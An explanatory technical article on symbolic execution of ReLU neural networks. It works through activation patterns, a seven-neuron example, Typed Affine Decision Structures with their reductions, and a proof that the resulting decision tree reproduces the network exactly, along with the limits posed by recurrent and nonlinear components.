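# Symbolic Execution of Piecewise-Linear Neural Networks: Why Exhaustive Analysis Is Possible in Principle and Infeasible in Practice

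## Symbolic execution and ReLU networks

Symbolic execution analyzes a program by running it on symbols instead of numbers and following every branch that some input can take. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s for testing and debugging software. A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU amounts to one if statement, so a trained ReLU network is in effect a program. Running that program symbolically divides the possible inputs into finitely many groups and gives an exact formula for the network's output on each group. A network of practical size almost always has too many groups to list.

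### Running a program on symbols

King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, describes symbolic execution as a middle ground between testing a program and proving it correct. A test run checks only one input. A proof of correctness covers every input, but the programmer must first write a precise specification and then complete the proof. Symbolic execution runs the program once for a whole class of inputs.

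In symbolic execution, a program receives symbols α₁, α₂ and so on instead of numbers. An assignment then stores a formula written in terms of these symbols. For example, a procedure that adds its three inputs returns α₁ + α₂ + α₃, so one run gives the result for every triple of integers. The *symbolic state* consists of the variables' current values, written as expressions in the input symbols.

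Programs with if statements need a second record, the *path condition*, which is the conjunction of all tests passed so far, written as constraints on the input symbols. It starts as "true". At an if statement, the execution engine substitutes the current expressions into the test to get a condition q on the inputs, then checks whether the path condition implies q or its negation. If it implies either one, all inputs that reach this point take the same branch, and execution continues along it. If it implies neither, some inputs take each branch, so execution forks into two copies, one with q added to its path condition and the other with the negation of q.

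A five-line program is enough to show this. Let x be any real number.

```
1  read x
2  y := x + 1
3  if x > 2 then y := y + x
4  if y < 0 then y := 0
5  return y
```

Two if statements give four conceivable paths. With the symbol α for the input, they look as follows.

| x > 2 in line 3 | y < 0 in line 4 | Path condition | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | α > 2 and 2α + 1 < 0 | none (no such α) |
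| true | false | α > 2 | 2α + 1 |
| false | true | α < −1 | 0 |
| false | false | −1 ≤ α ≤ 2 | α + 1 |

A path is *feasible* if at least one input satisfies its path condition. The first path is infeasible because its input would have to be both above 2 and below −1/2. This contradiction appears only after the engine replaces y in line 4 with 2α + 1, the value of y on that branch. The three remaining rows describe the program completely, because every number satisfies exactly one of their conditions and the formula beside that condition gives the result.

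King arranged the paths in an execution tree, with a fork wherever the execution splits. He pointed out that at least one actual input leads to each leaf, and that no input leads to more than one. He also observed that running the program on numbers gives the same result as running it on symbols and then substituting the numbers. The formula at a leaf can therefore replace the program for the inputs that lead to that leaf.

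Modern tools follow the same scheme. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes engines that pass each path condition to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula containing arithmetic. Most engines do this at every branch and drop a branch as soon as the solver proves its condition unsatisfiable. The solver also produces concrete test cases. In the survey's opening example, an assertion about two 32-bit integers fails for a = 2 and b = 0 and very few other pairs, so random testing would probably miss the fault, but the solver finds the failing pair by solving the path condition.

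### Why ordinary programs resist exhaustive execution

King noted that if the tree is finite and someone has specified what a correct output is, going through the whole tree and proving the program correct are "exactly the same process." He presented this as an ideal, and most programs fall short of it for one of three reasons.

Loops are the most obvious obstacle to exhaustive symbolic execution. One of King's examples raises x to the power y by repeated multiplication. With symbols for both inputs, the first pass through the loop tests whether α₂ ≥ 1, the second whether α₂ ≥ 2, and so on. The path condition never determines the result, so execution forks on every pass. One copy returns a power of α₁ and the other continues the loop, which never ends. Loops cause this problem only when the number of passes has no bound. King also ran a binary search on a sorted array. With the array length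 fixed at five and symbols for all the elements, the tree had eleven leaves, one for each of the five places where the search can find the item and one for each of the six gaps where it can fail to. With a symbol for the array's upper limit, the tree was infinite. Engines commonly stop a loop after some number of passes, but Baldoni and colleagues warn that this may miss the interesting paths.

Memory writes and external code can also change the program's state in ways the engine cannot observe or determine. If a program writes to the array element A(i) and i is a symbol, the engine cannot determine which element has changed. It can fork once for every possible element, or store a conditional value ("if i = 1 then …") in each of them, but King found neither remedy very satisfactory. Calls to external functions can be worse. Baldoni and colleagues describe a program that passes x to a library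 function, which overwrites x with its absolute value, and then tests the sign of x. An engine that cannot analyse the library function records the condition α ≥ 0, solves for the opposite, and proposes −1 as an input that should reach the other branch. The function turns −1 into 1, so the program takes the same branch again. The survey cites a report of such mismatches at rates above 60 per cent in SAGE, a tool that uses concrete runs to guide the symbolic analysis.

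The third obstacle is that path conditions can be hard or even impossible to solve. King's miniature language has only integer variables, addition, subtraction, multiplication and a test for whether an expression is non-negative. But multiplying variables produces polynomials, and it follows from Yuri Matiyasevich's 1970 answer to Hilbert's tenth problem that no algorithm can decide for every system of polynomial inequalities whether it has an integer solution. An engine with an imperfect solver may therefore fail to detect that a path is infeasible and explore executions that can never happen. Solvers have improved greatly since 1976, but Baldoni and colleagues still count nonlinear arithmetic among the major obstacles to efficiency.

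A program can be free of all three and still have too many paths to analyse exhaustively. Twenty independent if statements in a row have 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and forty have about a trillion. This exponential growth in the number of paths with the number of branches is called *path explosion*. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications, reports that most research has gone into path explosion and the difficulty of solving constraints. Coverage is incomplete in practical tools, and *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) classes the technique as an under-approximation because the analyser does not visit every possible path.

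### Networks made of affine layers and ReLUs

A feed-forward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant (its bias) to get its *pre-activation*. It then applies an activation function to the pre-activation. Training sets the weights and biases, and everything below concerns trained networks, in which they are constants.

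For a whole layer at once, the weights form a matrix W and the biases a vector b. If h stands for the outputs of the previous layer, the layer computes

z = Wh + b, and then max(0, z) in each component.

The first step is an *affine function*, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Most writers on neural networks call this "linear", although strictly a linear function has no constant term. The second step is the ReLU. A *ReLU network* alternates the two, and its last layer usually omits the ReLU. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this definition covers convolutional layers, the standard building block of image classifiers, as well as layers in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the layer before. Many classifiers end with softmax, a function that turns the outputs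 into probabilities. Softmax does not change which output is largest, so an analysis of the predicted label can leave it out.

Without the ReLUs, the layers of a deep network would collapse into one, because a composition of affine functions is affine. The ReLUs make the network's behaviour depend on which neurons have a positive pre-activation. The *activation pattern* of an input records whether each ReLU neuron is on (positive pre-activation, passed through unchanged) or off (replaced by zero). A pre-activation of exactly zero counts as off here. Authors differ on this convention, but it doesn't affect the network's output.

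*Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) has an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons. The two neurons of the first layer have the pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The third neuron, in the second layer, adds their outputs and subtracts 1:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 1.

At the input (0, −2) the pre-activations are 2, −2 and 1, so the pattern is on, off, on. At (−1, 0) all three pre-activations are −1, so all three neurons are off. Three neurons allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but only seven occur. If the first two neurons are off, the third neuron's pre-activation equals its bias of −1, so it must be off too. The pattern off, off, on is therefore a path that no input can take, like the first row in the table above.

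The example also shows how a network can be nonlinear overall but affine in pieces. The third neuron switches where its pre-activation crosses zero. This happens on the line x₁ = 1/2 when both first-layer neurons are on, on x₁ − x₂ = 1 when only the first is on, and on x₁ + x₂ = 1 when only the second is on. The boundary is therefore straight within each first-layer activation pattern and bends where the pattern changes.

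### Polyhedra and linear programs

Once the pattern is fixed, its conditions are linear inequalities in the inputs. For the pattern on, off, on, they are x₁ − x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 1. The third implies the first, so the last two define an infinite wedge in the plane. A set of points that satisfies finitely many linear inequalities is a *polyhedron*. Half-planes, cubes and this wedge are examples. A polyhedron is always convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, but it can be unbounded.

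Every input has exactly one activation pattern, so the patterns partition the input space. Papers differ in what they count, so their totals are not always comparable. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) leaves out patterns that occur only on sets of lower dimension, such as a single line in the plane, whereas *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) also counts these thin sets as regions.

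A *linear program* can determine whether any input produces a given pattern. It maximises or minimises a linear function under linear inequalities, or just finds a point that satisfies them. To handle strict inequalities, we replace each condition of the form "greater than 0" with "at least t" and make t as large as possible. The pattern occurs exactly when t can be positive. For the example's missing pattern (off, off, on), the third neuron's condition becomes −1 ≥ t. The largest possible t is −1, so no input produces the pattern. For the wedge, t can grow without limit, so its pattern does occur.

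Known algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, provided the unknowns may be any real numbers. (If the unknowns must be integers, the problem is NP-hard, and no polynomial-time method is known.) The tractability of linear programs is a large part of why ReLU networks have attracted optimisation researchers. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) surveys the use of linear and mixed-integer programming (in which some of the unknowns must be integers) to train, verify and shrink neural networks.

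Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, made the connection with King's method explicit by treating each ReLU as a branch and each activation pattern as a path through a program. That program has none of the unbounded loops, hidden changes of state or nonlinear conditions that complicate symbolic execution of ordinary software. But a network with N neurons can have up to 2^N activation patterns. Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, treat a hundred neurons as a minimum for most models of interest, and a network of that size can have up to about 10³⁰ patterns.

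## Turning a network into a program and executing it symbolically

A network with 10³⁰ possible patterns still has a short program, because the code's length grows with the number of neurons, not the number of patterns. Schlüter and Nolte write this program with three rules, one each for the sequence of layers, affine functions and activation functions.

### From layers to statements

The first rule turns the layers into consecutive blocks of code. All the blocks work on one variable, a vector x, whose length may change because layers differ in width. The second rule turns an affine layer into the assignment x := Wx + b, where W and b are constants.

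The third rule covers any activation function that is affine on each of finitely many convex pieces. It produces a chain of if statements, with one test for each piece and the affine function of that piece as the assignment under the test. The ReLU of a single number has two pieces, and the second needs no code because the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. One line per neuron is enough:

```
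if xᵢ ≤ 0 then xᵢ := 0
```

Applying the third rule to a whole layer of k neurons at once would need 2^k branches, because the layer's ReLU has a different affine formula for each combination of signs. A layer of four neurons would need 16 branches, and a layer of sixteen would need 65,536. Schlüter and Nolte instead split the layer's ReLU into k *partial ReLUs*, each of which applies ReLU to one component and copies the rest. No neuron's ReLU depends on any other neuron in its layer, so applying the partial ReLUs one after another, in any order, has the same effect as applying them all at once. A layer of k neurons then needs k if statements, and a network with N neurons needs N.

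Using one if statement per neuron shortens the program but doesn't reduce the number of paths. The two branches of an if statement meet again at the next line of the program text, but symbolic execution keeps them apart, so four if statements in a row still allow 16 paths, as many as a single 16-way case split. Handling one neuron at a time does let an engine discard a contradictory combination of signs before it reaches the layer's remaining neurons.

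The tools DeepCheck, by Gopinath and colleagues, and NeuroSPF, which writes the network out as Java code, rest on essentially the same translation.

### The symbolic state as a matrix and a vector

In an ordinary program, the expressions in the symbolic state can become longer with every assignment. In a ReLU program they keep a fixed form. Let u be the vector of input symbols. At every point on a path, the program's variable x is an affine function of u,

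x = Wu + b,

so the engine only has to store the pair (W, b). Execution begins with the identity matrix, a zero vector and the path condition "true".

Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, define the execution by its effect on this pair and on the path condition. They count a pre-activation of zero as on. With zero counted as off, as above, their rules read:

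- An affine layer with matrix V and vector c replaces (W, b) with (VW, Vb + c). The path condition stays the same.
- If neuron i is on, (W, b) stays the same, and the path condition gains the inequality Wᵢu + bᵢ > 0, where Wᵢ is the i-th row of W.
- If neuron i is off, the path condition gains Wᵢu + bᵢ ≤ 0, and the engine then sets the row Wᵢ and the number bᵢ to zero.

Execution forks when the neuron is on for some inputs on the path and off for others.

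The first rule is ordinary substitution: V(Wu + b) + c = (VW)u + (Vb + c). Setting row i to zero is the same as multiplying by an identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry replaced by zero. Every step along a path is therefore affine, and so is the result. This means that a test on a neuron in any layer is a linear inequality in the original inputs, with one coefficient for each input and a constant. At every layer, the matrix W has one row for each neuron in that layer and one column for each network input. Only the path condition grows with depth, by at most one inequality per neuron.

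### A network with seven neurons

Schlüter and Nolte's main example has two inputs, a and b, a first layer of four neurons, a second layer of three, and one output. To avoid confusion with the input b, we call the vector in the symbolic state the constant part. Their rules give the following program, with the second layer's vector renamed y for readability.

```
 1  read a, b
 2  x := (a + 2b,  a − 2b,  −a − 2b,  −a + 2b)
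 3  if x₁ ≤ 0 then x₁ := 0
 4  if x₂ ≤ 0 then x₂ := 0
 5  if x₃ ≤ 0 then x₃ := 0
 6  if x₄ ≤ 0 then x₄ := 0
 7  y := (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2,  x₁ − 6,  x₄ − 6)
 8  if y₁ ≤ 0 then y₁ := 0
 9  if y₂ ≤ 0 then y₂ := 0
10  if y₃ ≤ 0 then y₃ := 0
11  return −y₁ + 3y₂ + 3y₃
```

Seven if statements allow 2⁷ = 128 paths. Most are impossible, many of them because of the first layer alone. The third pre-activation is the negative of the first, and the fourth is the negative of the second, so exactly one neuron of each pair is on except on the lines a + 2b = 0 and a − 2b = 0. With a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, these lines cut the plane into right, top, bottom and left sectors, which account for four of the 16 first-layer patterns.

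On the lines themselves, both neurons of a pair have a pre-activation of zero and count as off. This adds a few patterns that occur only on part of a line or at the origin. Schlüter and Nolte's printed tree omits them, which does not change the function the network computes, because a neuron with a pre-activation of zero outputs zero whether the engine treats it as on or off. The count of 13 leaves below includes only patterns that occupy an area of the plane.

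Take the right sector, where a + 2b > 0 and a − 2b > 0. Together these conditions mean that a is greater than 2|b|. The first two neurons are on and the last two are off, so x = (a + 2b, a − 2b, 0, 0) when execution reaches line 7. The sum of the four components is 2a, and the second layer's pre-activations are

y = (2a − 2, a + 2b − 6, −6).

The third neuron is off throughout the sector. The first is on when a > 1, and the sector contains points on both sides of that boundary.

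Suppose the first neuron is off, so a ≤ 1. In this sector 2b is less than a, so a + 2b is less than 2a, which is at most 2. The second neuron is on only when a + 2b > 6, so it is off too. All three neurons output zero, and so does the network.

Now suppose the first neuron is on. The second can then be on or off: it is on at (10, 0), where a + 2b = 10, and off at (3, 1), where a + 2b = 5. If it is off, the network returns −(2a − 2) = −2a + 2. If it is on, the network returns

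−(2a − 2) + 3(a + 2b − 6) = a + 6b − 16.

These are the sector's three leaves. An engine derives the same formulas from the matrices. The table below traces the state along the path to the leaf −2a + 2.

| After line | Rows of W | Constant part | Added to the path condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0) | |
| 2 | (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, −2), (−1, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | |
| 3 | unchanged | unchanged | a + 2b > 0 |
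| 4 | unchanged | unchanged | a − 2b > 0 |
| 5 | (1, 2), (1, −2), (0, 0), (−1, 2) | unchanged | nothing new (line 3 implies −a − 2b ≤ 0) |
| 6 | (1, 2), (1, −2), (0, 0), (0, 0) | unchanged | nothing new (line 4 implies −a + 2b ≤ 0) |
| 7 | (2, 0), (1, 2), (0, 0) | (−2, −6, −6) | |
| 8 | unchanged | unchanged | 2a − 2 > 0 |
| 9 | (2, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | (−2, 0, −6) | a + 2b − 6 ≤ 0 |
| 10 | unchanged | (−2, 0, 0) | nothing new (−6 ≤ 0 always holds) |
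| 11 | (−2, 0) | 2 | |

The input (3, 1) satisfies all four recorded inequalities: 5 > 0, 1 > 0, 4 > 0 and −1 ≤ 0. The formula at the end of the path gives −2 · 3 + 2 = −4. Running the program on (3, 1) gives the same value. The first layer outputs (5, 1, 0, 0), and the second layer's pre-activations are (4, −1, −6). The ReLU changes these to (4, 0, 0), so the output is −4.

The other sectors work in the same way. In the top sector, the first and fourth neurons are on, and y = (4b − 2, a + 2b − 6, −a + 2b − 6). All three second-layer neurons can switch, but if either the second or the third is on, b must be greater than 3/2, so the first is on too. Only five of the eight combinations are therefore possible. In the bottom sector, the second and third neurons are on, y = (−4b − 2, −6, −6), and only the first second-layer neuron can switch. In the left sector, y = (−2a − 2, −6, −a + 2b − 6).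 This sector has three leaves by the same argument as the right sector, with the third neuron taking the place of the second.

| Sector | Second-layer neurons that are on | Condition within the sector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | none | a ≤ 1 | 0 |
| Right | first | a > 1 and a + 2b ≤ 6 | −2a + 2 |
| Right | first, second | a + 2b > 6 | a + 6b − 16 |
| Top | none | b ≤ 1/2 | 0 |
| Top | first | b > 1/2, a + 2b ≤ 6 and −a + 2b ≤ 6 | −4b + 2 |
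| Top | first, second | a + 2b > 6 and −a + 2b ≤ 6 | 3a + 2b − 16 |
| Top | first, third | a + 2b ≤ 6 and −a + 2b > 6 | −3a + 2b − 16 |
| Top | all three | a + 2b > 6 and −a + 2b > 6 | 8b − 34 |
| Bottom | none | b ≥ −1/2 | 0 |
| Bottom | first | b < −1/2 | 4b + 2 |
| Left | none | a ≥ −1 | 0 |
| Left | first | a < −1 and −a + 2b ≤ 6 | 2a + 2 |
| Left | first, third | −a + 2b > 6 | −a + 6b − 16 |

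The table fully describes the function the network computes. The regions for the four rows with output 0 meet at the origin and together fill the rectangle with a between −1 and 1 and b between −1/2 and 1/2. The whole edge of this rectangle is the switching boundary of the first neuron in the second layer, with one side in each sector.

### Typed Affine Decision Structures

A table is a poor way to store thousands of leaves, since finding the right row may mean checking every condition. The execution tree already provides a better order for checking them. After execution, Schlüter and Nolte discard the program text and intermediate states, keeping only the tests and the final affine functions. They call the result a *Typed Affine Decision Structure* (TADS).

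A TADS is a binary decision tree, or a graph made from such a tree by letting branches share nodes. Each inner node holds a linear inequality in the network's inputs and has two successors, one for inputs that satisfy the inequality and one for the rest. Each leaf holds an affine function. "Typed" means that every test and every leaf takes the same n inputs, and every leaf returns the same m outputs. *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) renames the tree version AffTree.

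To evaluate a TADS, one starts at the root, takes the branch selected by each test until reaching a leaf, and applies the function there to the same input. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) uses |x₁ − x₂| as an example. Its TADS needs one test, on the sign of x₁ − x₂, and two leaves, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. A ReLU network computes the same function by adding the outputs of two neurons whose pre-activations are these two expressions.

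For the seven-neuron network and the input (3, 1), the evaluation goes as follows:

1. a + 2b > 0? Yes, 5 is positive.
2. a − 2b > 0? Yes, 1 is positive.
3. 2a − 2 > 0? Yes, 4 is positive.
4. a + 2b − 6 > 0? No, the value is −1.
5. The leaf is −2a + 2, which gives −4.

Four tests are enough here, even though the network has seven neurons. In general, a tree whose longest path has h tests has at most 2^h leaves, and h can't exceed the number of neurons. The unpruned tree for this network would have 127 tests and 128 leaves. Schlüter and Nolte's tree has 12 tests and 13 leaves, and no path in it has more than five tests.

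Besides executing the network path by path, Schlüter and colleagues construct a small TADS for each layer, or even for each neuron, and compose them. To compose two TADS, they attach a copy of the second to every leaf of the first and substitute the leaf's affine function into the copied tests and leaves. In the seven-neuron network, the test y₁ > 0 becomes 2a − 2 > 0 below the right sector's leaf and 4b − 2 > 0 below the top sector's. Composition gives the same result as symbolic execution, and they prove that both agree with the network on every input.

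### Removing implied tests

The smaller tree comes from what Schlüter and colleagues call *vacuity reduction*. A test is vacuous if the results of earlier tests on its path already determine its result. For example, once an earlier test has established that a + 2b > 0, the test on −a − 2b in the fifth line of the program can have only one result. The reduction deletes each vacuous test, connects its predecessor directly to the successor that inputs can still reach, and drops the other successor with everything below it.

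The engine detects a vacuous test by using linear programs to check whether one of the two answers contradicts the path condition. Every continuation of an infeasible path is also infeasible, so Schlüter checks the tree from the root downwards. In a balanced tree, a contradiction after two tests removes a quarter of the tree. In the seven-neuron network, the implied answers in lines 5 and 6 reduce the 128 paths to 32 before execution reaches the second layer.

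He also avoids solving about half of the linear programs by reusing earlier solutions. When the solver finds that a path is feasible, it usually returns an input that follows the path. This input must take one of the two branches at the next test, so that branch is feasible and needs no check. For instance, if the solver has found (3, 1) for the right sector, the engine evaluates 2a − 2 at that point and gets 4, so the branch a > 1 is feasible. Only the branch a ≤ 1 still needs a linear program. For a tree with n leaves, reusing solutions reduces the number of linear programs from 2n − 2, one for each node below the root, to n.

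### Sharing equivalent nodes

The other reduction merges nodes that compute the same function. Schlüter and colleagues redirect all edges that lead to one of them to the other, and delete whatever no edge can reach any longer. One node must not lie below the other, or the graph could acquire a cycle. In the example the four leaves with output 0 become one, so ten leaves remain. Thirteen paths still lead to them, so merging saves storage without changing the number of cases. (Whether the network has ten regions or 13 depends on what one counts as a region.)

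Trained networks probably offer fewer opportunities for sharing than this example, which has small whole-number weights. Schlüter puts the probability that two tests coincide at zero, because their coefficients come from a continuum. Some leaves will still coincide in any network, because the output equals its constant term whenever all neurons of the last hidden layer are off, whatever happened in earlier layers. The four zero leaves in the example arise this way.

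It makes sense to remove the implied tests before merging. In a tree, only one path leads to each test, so the engine has a single path condition to examine. After merging, several paths can lead to the same node, and the engine can delete that node's test only if all of those paths imply the same answer.

Even with both reductions, one function can have many different TADS. In the right sector, an engine could test a + 2b > 6 before a > 1. A positive answer would make the second test unnecessary, and the tree would have a different shape but the same three leaves. Binary decision diagrams, which represent functions of true-or-false variables, avoid this ambiguity because each function has exactly one reduced diagram once the order of the variables is fixed. Schlüter and colleagues consider such a standard form unrealistic for TADS. The tests depend on one another, and those in later layers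 depend on the answers in earlier ones, as with the four different tests for a single neuron in the example. Fixing an order for all of them would typically make the structure doubly exponential in the number of neurons. Their implementation therefore looks for equivalent nodes heuristically, and two TADS that look different may still compute the same function.

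## Why the execution is complete and exact, and what each condition rules out

The seven-neuron tree and its network agree at the input (3, 1), but one agreement proves nothing about the other inputs. Schlüter and colleagues prove that the two always agree. Write N(x) for the network's output on the input x, and T(x) for the result of evaluating the TADS on x. Then

T(x) = N(x) for every x in ℝⁿ,

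where ℝⁿ is the set of all lists of n real numbers. The equation contains two properties. Symbolic execution of a ReLU network is *complete*, because every input follows some path to a leaf. It is also *exact*, because the formula at that leaf gives the network's true output and not an approximation.

### The proof

The proof compares two runs of the same program, one on numbers and one on symbols. Fix an input x, and let hₖ(x) be the vector that the program holds after its first k statements when it runs on x. After the same k statements, symbolic execution has produced a collection of states, each with a matrix W, a vector b and a path condition. The following claim holds for every k:

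*x satisfies the path condition of exactly one state, and in that state Wx + b = hₖ(x).*

Before the first statement there is only one state. Its path condition is "true", its matrix is the identity and its vector is zero, so Wx + b = x, the program's starting value. Suppose the claim holds after k statements, and let (W, b) belong to the one state whose path condition x satisfies. The next statement can do one of three things.

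- **It applies an affine layer** with matrix V and vector c. The program computes Vhₖ(x) + c. By assumption this equals V(Wx + b) + c = (VW)x + (Vb + c), which is the new symbolic state evaluated at x. The path condition stays the same.
- **It tests neuron i, and the neuron is on for x.** The number tested is the i-th component of hₖ(x), which by assumption equals Wᵢx + bᵢ. Since this number is positive, x satisfies the inequality that symbolic execution adds on the "on" branch and violates the one on the "off" branch. Neither run changes its vector.
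- **It tests neuron i, and the neuron is off for x.** Now x satisfies only the inequality on the "off" branch. Both runs set the i-th component to zero.

If x does not satisfy a state's path condition, it cannot satisfy the path conditions of that state's successors, because execution only adds constraints. The claim therefore holds after k + 1 statements. The program has finitely many statements, so the claim also holds after the last one, where the states are the leaves and hₖ(x) is N(x).

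The clean-up steps don't change this result. No input follows an infeasible path, so removing one has no effect, and merging two nodes that compute the same function leaves the function unchanged.

Schlüter and colleagues divide the argument differently. They first show that the path conditions at any given depth split ℝⁿ into non-overlapping polyhedra, and then follow the numerical and symbolic runs in parallel through the three cases. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, reach a similar result one layer at a time. They write each layer as a difference of two simpler functions,

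max(0, Ax + b) = max(A₊x + b, A₋x) − A₋x,

where A₊ holds the positive entries of A, and A₋ holds the absolute values of the negative ones. By induction over the layers, they prove that a choice of sign for every neuron determines a single region, which may be empty.

Since a pre-activation of zero counts as off here, an input on a boundary follows only one path. *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "at least zero" on one branch and "at most zero" on the other, so neighbouring pieces share their boundary. This works because ReLU is continuous. The paper's compiled structure, a graph with polyhedral conditions on its edges, also gives the same output as the network at every input.

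The theorem shows only that the tree matches the network, so the tree reproduces the network's mistakes, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The theorem also doesn't limit the tree's size, which is finite but may be exponential in the number of neurons. It requires a program with finitely many statements, a state consisting only of W and b, affine assignments and linear tests. It also requires exact arithmetic, which is implicit in every formula above.

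### No unbounded loops

The program has finitely many statements, so the induction has a last step. The tree is also finite, because there are finitely many tests and each at most doubles the number of states.

A feed-forward network contains loops when it runs on a computer. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes a loop over the rows and another over the columns. But the layer widths fix the number of passes in advance, so no symbolic test decides whether a loop continues, and a compiler can write out every pass as a separate statement.

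Recurrent networks are different. They read a sequence one element at a time and apply the same layer at every step, carrying a vector h from one step to the next:

h := max(0, Wh + Ux + b),

where x is the current element of the sequence and U is a second matrix of constants. For sequences of a fixed length L, we can write out the L steps one after another and get an ordinary feed-forward network. If h has k components, this network has kL ReLUs and up to 2^(kL) activation patterns. Ten recurrent neurons have up to about 10¹⁵ patterns on sequences of length five, and about 10³⁰ on sequences of length ten.

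Even one neuron can reach this limit. For example, the rule h := max(0, h + x) keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. Whatever happened before, the next number in the sequence can make the total positive or negative, so every path forks again at each step. Three steps give eight feasible paths, and twenty steps give about a million. Merging helps a lot in this case, because the eight paths end in only four formulas: 0, x₃, x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

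The tree for length three cannot process a sequence of length four, so no finite tree covers sequences of every length. A better method would not fix this in general. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks with rational weights and a piecewise-linear activation can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a network ever reaches a given state would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

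The same obstacle appears whenever the length of a computation depends on the data. A language model, for instance, produces tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time until it produces an end marker. Capping the length of the answer bounds the loop, but the analysis must then cover one copy of the whole network for each token the cap allows.

### No side effects

Symbolic array indices and calls to outside code, which cause problems for symbolic execution engines on ordinary programs, don't occur in a ReLU network. W and b record everything that later statements can use. N(x) is also well defined because there is no hidden state. If the output depended on anything besides x, T(x) would have no single value to equal.

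A network in training breaks this condition because its weights change after every batch of examples. If we treated the weights as symbols too, the product Wx would multiply two unknowns, and the state would no longer be affine.

Batch normalisation is a layer that rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread. During training it computes both from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on which other images happen to be in the batch. At inference, when the trained network is in use, the layer applies a stored mean μ and variance σ²:

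γ(z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where γ and β are trained constants and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only z varies, so this is an affine function, and an engine can merge it into the layer before. If a = γ / √(σ² + ε), the neuron's weights are multiplied by a and its bias becomes a(b − μ) + β.

Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. At inference it normally does nothing or multiplies by a constant. Some users keep it active and run the network many times to see how much the answers vary. Each fixed choice of dropped neurons gives a ReLU network with its own tree, but no single tree describes the random procedure.

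### Linear assignments and linear tests

Affine functions stay affine when composed, so the state remains a matrix and a vector, and every test remains a linear inequality in the inputs.

A single nonlinear assignment can make every later test that uses its result nonlinear in the inputs. Suppose a program sets y := x₁x₂ and then tests whether y > 1. The test is linear in y, but substituting for y gives x₁x₂ > 1. This inequality holds in two regions with curved boundaries, one where both inputs are positive and one where both are negative. Neither region is a polyhedron, and a linear program cannot describe their union.

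With linear conditions, by contrast, an engine can check each path by solving a linear program. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that this takes polynomial time when the coefficients are rational. Trained weights are rational because a floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Multiplying the matrices along a path makes the numerators and denominators longer, but only roughly in proportion to the network's depth. An engine that uses fractions throughout can therefore decide each path exactly.

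These checks treat the inputs as real numbers, but each pixel in an ordinary greyscale image has only 256 possible values. A path can therefore be feasible for real inputs and still lead to a leaf that no image reaches. Identifying these leaves requires solving integer problems instead of linear programs. The equation T(x) = N(x) still holds for every image, since it holds for all real inputs.

### Which components qualify

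A layer qualifies if it computes an affine function on each of finitely many polyhedra. Duan and colleagues list convolution, average pooling, batch normalisation at inference and residual connections among the affine components, which do not cause forks. The components they list as causing forks include ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value and maximum.

| Component | What it computes | Symbolic execution |
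|---|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling | weighted sums with constant weights | new W and b, no test |
| Batch normalisation at inference | constant scaling and shift | new W and b, no test |
| Skip connection | sum of this layer's and an earlier layer's output | new W and b, no test |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value | two affine pieces | one test per neuron |
| Hard tanh, hard sigmoid | three affine pieces | up to two tests per neuron |
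| Max pooling over k values | the largest value | k − 1 comparisons |
| Sigmoid, tanh, GELU | a smooth curve | state no longer affine |
| Gated unit | product of two input-dependent values | state no longer affine |
| Layer normalisation | division by the spread of the current values | state no longer affine |
| Attention | products and exponentials of input-dependent values | state no longer affine |

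*Skip connections* (also called residual connections) add the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one. The engine has to store the earlier output, which it can do by keeping those rows in W and b until the later layer uses them. The sum of two affine functions is affine, so nothing else changes. Joyce and Verschelde extend their region-finding algorithm to networks with any number of skip connections by changing only the formula for a layer's input.

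*Leaky ReLU* multiplies negative numbers by a small constant γ instead of replacing them with zero. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, split the inputs at zero as for ReLU, and on the negative side scale the neuron's value by γ. In the rules used here, the engine would multiply row i of W and the number bᵢ by γ. Alternatively, one can build the function from two ReLUs as max(0, x) − γ·max(0, −x). (Joyce and Verschelde use this construction too, though their printed formula lacks the minus sign inside the second ReLU.)

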